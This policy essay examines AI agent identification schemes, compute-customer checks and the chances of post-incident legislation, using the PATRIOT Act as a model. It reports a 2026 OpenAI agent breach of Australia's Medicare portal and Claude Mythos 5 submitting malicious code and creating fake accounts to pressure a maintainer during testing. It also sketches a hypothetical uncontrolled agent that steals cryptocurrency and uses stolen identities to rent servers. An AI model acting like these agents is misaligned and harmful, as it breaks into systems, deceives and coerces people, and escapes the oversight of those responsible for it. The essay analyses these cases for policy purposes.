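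The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That document, which announced a conference talk on 10 November, still called the project "planned". In the meantime, NIST staff had written two blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with principles for building one. None of this is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and government purchasing.

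In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told NIST that agents need finer control than most identity systems yet provide.

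Private companies have moved faster, because shops want to sell to agents without letting in malicious bots. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, proposed Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign their web requests. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on it. Each card network keeps a directory of its registered agents. Visa says its first specifications apply only to its own network.

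Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on proving what the customer authorised. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists FIDO among several bodies building ways to verify agents and get human approval for their actions.

| Scheme | What it would establish | Position in December 2026 |
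|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances (Chan and colleagues) | Which instance is acting, and its record | Research proposal |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Whose authority the agent has, and its limits | Research proposal |
| NIST identity project | How a business can identify its own agents | Planned; would produce guidance, not rules |
| Visa and Mastercard protocols | That a registered agent is browsing or paying | Published; extent of use unclear |
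| AP2 | What the customer agreed to buy and pay | Version 0.2, with sample code; FIDO is continuing the work |

The law requires much less. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that the United States had no federal legislation on AI identity, and this still seems to be true. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the duty does not extend to saying which system it is or who is responsible for it.

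### One purchase, step by step

Dana wants to buy the boots for less than $150 without watching the price herself. In this example, the shop uses both Visa's protocol and AP2. The steps follow Lohe and Allen's account and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks Dana wants. She approves this on a screen that the agent does not control, perhaps with a fingerprint. Her approval creates two signed "mandates", one with her conditions for the boots and the other with her budget and the card to use.
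2. The price falls to $140, and the agent visits the shop with a signed request. Cloudflare gets the agent's public key from Visa's directory and tests the signature. It also checks that the signature has not expired, that nobody has used it before, and that its label says the agent is browsing.
3. The shop signs the contents of the cart, which commits it to supplying the boots at that price. If it is unsure what Dana wants, it can insist that she come back and confirm.
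4. The agent completes the mandates, tying them to this cart and to $140.
5. The firm that holds Dana's card details checks that this agent may use the card, and issues a payment credential with suitable limits.
6. The agent sends a request labelled as a payment, and Cloudflare repeats its checks.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential covers this purchase. Dana's bank, which may also learn that an agent was involved, then approves the charge, refuses it or asks Dana to confirm.

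So Cloudflare checks the agent's identity twice for the shop, and the firm holding the card details checks the agent's authority once. The agent can also tell the shop whether Dana already has an account there, according to VentureBeat. But the key in Visa's directory belongs to a registered agent, and may not distinguish Dana's instance from another customer's. That would make it a less precise identifier than the one Chan and his co-authors proposed in 2024.

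### Who pays for a mistake

*AI Identity* found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so liability depends on ordinary law and the card networks' rules. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol's signed records provide only "supporting evidence" to help the networks settle liability. *Agents of Commerce*, an article about AP2, overstates their role when it says the payment processor can consult them to see which party is accountable.

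The evidence would often be useful. If the shop sent the wrong boots, its signature on the cart would show what it had promised. If the agent spent $240, the mandate would show that Dana had set a lower limit and that the firms checking the payment should have stopped it.

Responsibility for other mistakes is harder to assign. If the agent misunderstood Dana and she approved its summary without reading it carefully, her signature would count against her, even though the agent made the original mistake. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but the limit does not apply to charges made by someone the cardholder authorised. A court might well decide that Dana had authorised the purchase. If a thief stole the agent's private key and used it to place an order, that order could also be wrongly recorded as the agent's.

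### Agents without identifiers

Dana's agent carries an identifier because its developer wants shops to accept it. A criminal has no such reason to register an agent. If an agent had copied itself to a rented server and was no longer under anyone's control, no one would register it, and a law requiring it to register itself would be useless.

Congress dealt with shell banks by regulating the US banks that served them. A comparable rule for AI agents would apply to the businesses they need, such as payment firms, phone companies and compute providers. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments could require the most consequential services to obtain an ID from any AI system they deal with. Their main candidates are services that make large payments or contact people. A phone company, for instance, could require an ID before giving an agent a line.

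They recommend only limited experiments because the wider effects are uncertain. Unlike the shell-bank ban, their proposal would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a cap on how much those agents could do. A cap on each account would not restrain an agent that could open a thousand accounts. Chan and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper that one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using many fake accounts to play computer-generated music.

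A ban on dealing with unidentified agents would be harder to apply than the ban on dealing with shell banks. A New York bank knows when its customer is another bank, but a website often can't tell whether its visitor is a person or an agent using a person's browser and password, and CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep bots out, are unreliable. A business that had to refuse every unidentified agent might have to make all its customers prove that they were human. Many people would object to identifying themselves so that a business could find a few wrongdoers, the same objection they made to the know-your-customer rule of 1998.

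The duty would be least burdensome for businesses that already know their customers. A bank has verified who holds each account, so a law could make the account holder responsible for what any agent does with it. An uncontrolled agent would then need a stolen identity or a human accomplice to open an account. A separate agent identifier would add less at such a bank, mainly helping it stop one of a customer's agents without closing the account and helping investigators follow that agent to other services. Compute providers in the United States have no general duty to verify their customers, so a rule about agents would first have to require them to verify the account holder.

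Even a well-designed duty would leave ways around it. Chan and his co-authors compare lending an ID, or buying something for someone who lacks one, to buying alcohol for a minor. An agent with cryptocurrency could pay a foreign company that doesn't ask for identification. The shell-bank ban worked partly because a bank that wants to deal in dollars has few alternatives to an American correspondent account, but companies in many countries rent out servers.

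The duty would also fail to stop an identified agent that does harm, because its signature would be valid and the shop would let it in. Delegation limits are more useful against such an agent, because they restrict what it can do whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A service that noticed a problem could use the ID to alert the company running the agent, which could shut it down. Harm from identified agents may turn out to be more common than harm from unidentified ones, since most agents will probably belong to people who have no reason to hide them.

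### Anonymity, cost and false assurance

Identity binding requires someone to collect users' names. Chan and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They suggested that an intermediary could hold the names and release them only when needed, for example for legal action. An agent could also show that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who.

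This would hide the name from shops, but not necessarily from the government, because a court might extend the *Miller* ruling on bank records to an intermediary's records. Congress could prevent this by requiring a warrant in the law that created the duty.

Even if an agent's ID doesn't include a name, companies could use it to follow the agent from site to site, as they use cookies to follow people, and learn about its owner's habits. South and his co-authors would let people use separate credentials for work and private life, and disclose only the facts that each service needs. These measures would protect owners' privacy, but they would also make it harder to trace a harmful agent across services, which is one of the main reasons for having IDs.

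If shops required IDs, the burden would probably fall hardest on people who run their own agents. They would need an easy way to get an ID, or they would have to use a large company's agent instead. The 2024 paper suggests copying Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. That would make the technical part cheap, but Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address, and verifying a responsible person takes more work. Private registries could be another obstacle, since a small developer might have to satisfy Visa and Mastercard separately before its agent could shop widely.

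The last objection is that people would trust identified agents too much. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so identifying an agent does not guarantee how it will behave. Certificates can also be worthless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them at all, and a 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not. Chan and his co-authors suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they work. They also warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker's agent could use a stolen one and an innocent user might not have the money or expertise to prove the theft.

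## What these proposals would need after an AI incident

Seven things helped Title III become law 45 days after the attacks:

1. Much of the text was ready. Carl Levin's bill and H.R. 3886 supplied most of the wording on foreign banks.
2. The sponsors ran the right committees. Paul Sarbanes chaired the Senate Banking Committee and Michael Oxley its House counterpart.
3. Congress could add to an existing law, the Bank Secrecy Act, and give the new work to an existing department, the Treasury.
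4. The Senate put the measures into a bill that was certain to pass.
5. The banks had mostly stopped resisting.
6. The measures had a believable link to the attacks, since terrorists need money and banks move it.
7. Congress left the hardest details to regulators.

A single success can't show which of these conditions were necessary. The duty to identify ordinary customers became law even though its text wasn't written until October 2001, because it was short and left nearly everything to later rules. The link to the attacks had to be believable but didn't have to be accurate. The ban on shell banks passed although it had nothing to do with the plot.

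Sarbanes and Oxley again got a bill passed after a crisis the following summer. In June 2002 the Senate Banking Committee approved Sarbanes's bill on company accounts. A week later WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had misstated its expenses by $3.8 billion, and Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days after that. The accounting profession had fought the bill, so a big enough scandal can get a law passed without the regulated industry's consent, although that consent helps.

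### Two incidents in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test these conditions, because AI systems attacked real outsiders and legislators heard about it. In June an agent developed by OpenAI broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

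*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 25 September that laws starting in 2027 might require AI companies to report breaches and might tighten oversight of data centres. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal safeguards.

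On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or reporting incidents too slowly. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Another recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". At least 46 days had passed since the breach became public, about as long as Congress took to pass Title III, and Australia had not yet passed a new law. The response was still quick for an incident with minor effects.

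The announced measures did not include identifying compute customers or agents. That makes sense, because OpenAI knew whose agent it was, and the problem was that Canberra had not been told promptly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government too. An agent identifier might have helped the portal's operators, but only if they had noticed the intrusion and the agent had kept its identifier while breaking in.

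The second incident happened in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

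The response to the July incident was therefore mostly research, and no British law appears to have resulted. Supporters of agent identification can cite the fake accounts, since the model could not have opened them so easily on a site that checked its users' identities. But checks on compute customers would not have helped here either, because the institute was running the test itself.

### What Congress has drafted

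Attitudes in Washington had begun to change before the public knew of either incident. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, but they changed their tone in response to a demonstration of what a model could do rather than an accident.

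Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with two co-sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill followed the draft by seven weeks, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, which is fast for Congress. When the Medicare breach came to light in September, Congress already had a bill to work from, as it had in September 2001.

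Congress still did not vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that members felt pressure to act but did not agree on what to do.

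By early December there were three serious bills on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Trahan | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised since July; Obernolte not formally on the new version |
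| MONITOR | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to identify compute customers or AI agents in any of the three bills. The sponsors' own release on SAFE AI, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention one either. A summary can leave out a minor clause, but identifying customers or agents is not a main aim of these bills.

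The bills target developers, whose own models caused the incidents. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In September, Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Safety groups wrote to Senate leaders that month, citing a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asking for binding standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. Like the bills, their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), does not ask for identification. The bills fit the incidents of 2026 better than most of Title III fitted the September 11 plot, so they don't include identification requirements.

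The incidents may have led to stronger bills. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the whistleblowers, the elections and the June draft's many critics, who had objected to overriding state laws.

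Public opinion on the pace of AI development hardly changed after the summer's incidents. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults polled in late September held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February, before the incidents. The surveys offered different answer options, which could hide a small change, but a surge of alarm like that of September 2001 would have shown up. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, though 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Such a broad demand lets Congress choose almost any remedy, including one without a public campaign behind it, as with the ban on shell banks.

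### The seven conditions applied

| Condition | Identifying compute customers | Identifying AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finished statutory text | **Partly met.** Commerce wrote a full rule on foreign customers in 2024, and the House has passed a bill on remote access to restricted chips. No known bill covers American customers. | **Missing.** Researchers have designs and card networks have protocols, but there is no known bill. |
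| Sponsors in control of the right committees | **Partly met.** Committees in both chambers are questioning Nvidia and Commerce about diverted chips, but no committee leader is known to sponsor general customer checks. | **Missing.** No known sponsor. |
| Existing law and agency | **Met.** Commerce has emergency and export control powers over foreign customers, and a rule in force abroad. | **Partly met.** NIST works on standards but can't enforce them. |
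| A bill certain to pass | **Partly met.** Congress nearly always passes the annual defence bill, but only once a year. | **Partly met.** The same bill is available, with nothing ready to put in it. |
| Acceptance by industry | **Partly met.** Microsoft supports customer checks. Small providers would find them harder. | **Partly met.** Visa, Mastercard and Google identify agents voluntarily, which is not the same as accepting a duty. |
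| Believable link to the incident | **Partly met.** Strong for chips diverted to China, weak for both of the summer's incidents. | **Partly met.** An identifier might have told the portal's operators whom to call. |
| Detail left to later rules | **Met.** Congress could create the duty and let Commerce set the thresholds. | **Partly met.** Congress could order a standard, but must first decide which businesses have to ask for an identifier. |

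Proposals to identify compute customers are much further along than those to identify AI agents, mainly because the Commerce Department has already drafted rules for them. Their main weakness is in covering American customers. Commerce's powers come from laws on foreign threats and exports, so checking everyone who rents a server would require a new statute, and nobody seems to have drafted one.

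The committees look more promising from January, when the Democrats take over both chambers. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. She set out six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But every bill that hasn't become law lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, so Trahan, Schiff and the other sponsors, including those of the remote access bill, will have to reintroduce theirs.

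The Nvidia scandal has given compute checks a better chance of passing than any rogue agent has so far. At hearings in early December, Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused Jensen Huang of "very willful blindness" about chips that reached China through Megaspeed. Willful blindness has been enough to convict a money launderer since 1986, so Congress could apply an existing legal standard to providers that avoid asking who their customers are. The Senate Banking Committee, which wrote the Senate's half of Title III, also handles export controls, and it will question the Commerce Secretary on 17 December. These circumstances favour rules about Chinese companies and large numbers of chips, which would do little about an agent on one rented server.

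An existing agency may not be ready to enforce these proposals. For AI, that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce office that tests models. The June draft would have given it a basis in statute (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan by OpenAI, warns that a requirement for CAISI to assess models would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". That warning concerned roughly five leading developers. Customer checks would involve every company that rents out servers, so the enforcing agency would need far more inspectors or would have to rely on providers to police themselves.

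Industry support can also mean a weaker law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut. That is one critic's view of one draft, but the same could happen with identification rules. Providers might gladly accept a law that let each of them decide what counted as knowing a customer.

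### Disasters that changed no law

Congress passes no new law after many disasters, including some far worse than anything AI had caused by 2026. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls an event that pushes a problem onto the agenda a "focusing event". Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. His book *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An established community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes did as much damage but had no comparable community, and they led to much less discussion of new policy.

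The Medicare breach was a poor focusing event by this definition because it did little harm and officials did not hear of it for months. Agent identification has a research community, but its members have so far written more for engineers and other researchers than for Congress.

A drafted proposal and a shocked public may still not be enough to pass a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a bipartisan Senate amendment to extend background checks to more gun sales received 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although polls showed that most Americans supported the idea. Like a compute customer rule, the amendment would have made more sellers check who their buyers were. Gun owners' groups had organised against such checks for decades. Compute providers have no comparable mass membership, but a rule that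 covered every small account might create one, as the know-your-customer rule nearly did in 1999.

Even when a disaster gets a stalled proposal passed, Congress usually acts slowly. It had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months later, in August 1990. Anyone planning for an AI incident should treat the PATRIOT Act's 45 days as close to the fastest possible outcome. It is more likely that a law would take a year or more, or never pass.

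Some laws can pass without a disaster. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025, before the incidents of the following summer, and Illinois now has one too. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### An imaginary 45 days in 2027

The following events are hypothetical. On Monday 1 March 2027 the FBI announces that an AI agent has stolen $1 million in cryptocurrency and used it to rent 40 servers, each with eight GPUs. It opened accounts at 11 compute providers, nine of them American, using the stolen identities of three Americans. From these servers it disabled the appointment systems of two hospitals for four days. Nobody died, and nobody knows who started the agent.

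At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the 320 GPUs cost $19,200 a day, so the stolen money would last about 52 days. If each GPU scores 16,000 for total processing performance, the 320 total 5.1 million, less than half the threshold in Commerce's 2026 rule. That rule would not have applied anyway, because the customers appeared to be American and most of the servers were in the United States.

| Days | Dates | What could happen |
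|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The FBI announces the case. |
| 1–3 | 2–4 March | FinCEN sends the three stolen names to financial firms under section 314(a) and asks for urgent answers. No such system exists for compute providers, so agents call them one at a time. Large providers promise stricter checks. |
| 4–10 | 5–11 March | Commerce takes its 2024 proposal off the shelf and orders US providers to identify foreign customers, citing the emergency as its reason for not taking comments first. |
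| 11–17 | 12–18 March | Committees hold hearings. Sponsors promote the bills they already have, including licences for advanced models. |
| 18–30 | 19–31 March | Staff draft a two-page clause on identifying all compute customers. Members argue over small accounts and privacy. |
| 31–44 | 1–14 April | Leaders put the clause into an emergency bill that pays for hospital security and more investigators. |
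| 45 | 15 April | The president signs it. |

The calendar depends on Congress cancelling its Easter break and the president wanting a bill. The president's support is less far-fetched than it would have been in 2025. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

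A clause modeled on section 326 of Title III would have the best chance of passing. It would require compute providers to verify the identity of anyone opening an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable, and let the Commerce Department decide how. A power to send suspects' names to every provider might also pass, because the FBI could show that it had spent days telephoning providers. Legal protection for providers that share their suspicions and a duty to report serious AI incidents might pass too.

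On AI agents, Congress would probably only instruct NIST to write an identification standard within a year. A ban on serving unidentified agents would stall, because nobody has drafted one and websites often can't tell an agent from a person. A proposal to revive a register of company owners would also stall, because the Treasury has just finished exempting nearly every American company from the previous one.

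Disagreement over small accounts could keep the main clause from passing. A rule limited to large customers would have missed the imaginary agent at every provider, because it rented fewer than four servers from each on average. But extending the rule to small accounts would revive the privacy complaints of 1999. If Congress couldn't settle this in six weeks, it would probably let the Commerce Department set the threshold, and the argument would resume when the department proposed a number.

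Most of SAFE AI's measures would also start only 18 months after the bill is signed, which would be October 2028 if it were signed on 15 April 2027. Title III's customer identification rules required compliance 705 days after the Act was signed. At that pace, providers would have to check their customers from about 20 March 2029.

The checks probably would not have stopped this agent, which had real people's names and details. They would have forced it to obtain convincing documents or more stolen data, and some of its applications might have failed. The power to search by name would have been more useful, because once the FBI had one of the three names, it could have found the other American accounts within days.

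### The case against waiting for a crisis

Legislators in a hurry use proposals that have already been drafted. In 2001 these included rules on shell banks and corrupt officials, written for crimes other than terrorism. After an AI incident in 2027, they would be rules for finding Chinese companies and very large training runs, and their sponsors would have strong reasons to present them as the answer to an AI agent with 40 servers. The sponsors could sincerely believe this, as Levin did about his rules on correspondent accounts.

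Haste also makes for poor debate and, as Title III's faulty cross-references show, careless drafting. The Great American AI Act shows how slower debate can improve a bill. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. That feature was gone by December, but if a disaster had led Congress to pass the bill in June, the country might have been stuck with it.

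Powers granted in an emergency also tend to outlast it, and the records would be sensitive. A log of who rented which server, and when and from where they used it, could reveal a journalist's sources or a company's unreleased product. A future government might use it for purposes that nobody mentioned when the law passed.

A further, practical objection is that a group that counts on a crisis may wait for years and neglect measures that could be adopted without one, such as a NIST standard or a Commerce rule. It may also lose the public's trust if it seems to have hoped for a disaster.

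### Drafting before the crisis

Supporters of advance drafting can accept most of this. If Congress is likely to act quickly after a disaster anyway, it will do less harm with a text that people have already argued over. A draft written in 2026 could include protections that Title III lacked:

- An expiry date, perhaps four years after the rules take effect, so that the power ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Title III's review clause worked the other way round.
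- A list of the crimes for which investigators may search customers' names, to prevent another argument like the one over Las Vegas.
- A court order before anyone sees what a customer did on a server. Because of *Miller*, Congress would have to put this in the statute.
- A yearly audit by GAO, with published counts of searches, matches and mistaken matches.

Negotiators may drop such clauses when time is short. But the 2001 surveillance powers passed with an expiry date, so safeguards can survive if someone with leverage insists on them. Safeguards already in the text are easier to defend than ones a lone senator has to propose on the floor, as Russ Feingold did without success.

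Expiry dates do not guarantee that powers will lapse, either. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring powers permanent. The government used one of the other two, on business records, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice when the power came up for renewal in 2015, and let the power lapse in 2020. The expiry date did not stop the abuse, but it gave critics leverage because supporters needed their votes to renew the power by a set date.

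A harder problem is that having a text ready makes a law more likely to pass whether or not it fits the incident. Drafters can reduce that risk by testing their text against several imagined incidents beforehand. A clause with a training threshold would not cover the 40 servers. A clause covering every account would, but it would also require checks on millions of innocent customers. A draft limited to searches for known names might catch most of the agent's accounts without placing new requirements on anyone else. Congress has time to compare the three now, but would be unlikely to do so in the second week of March.
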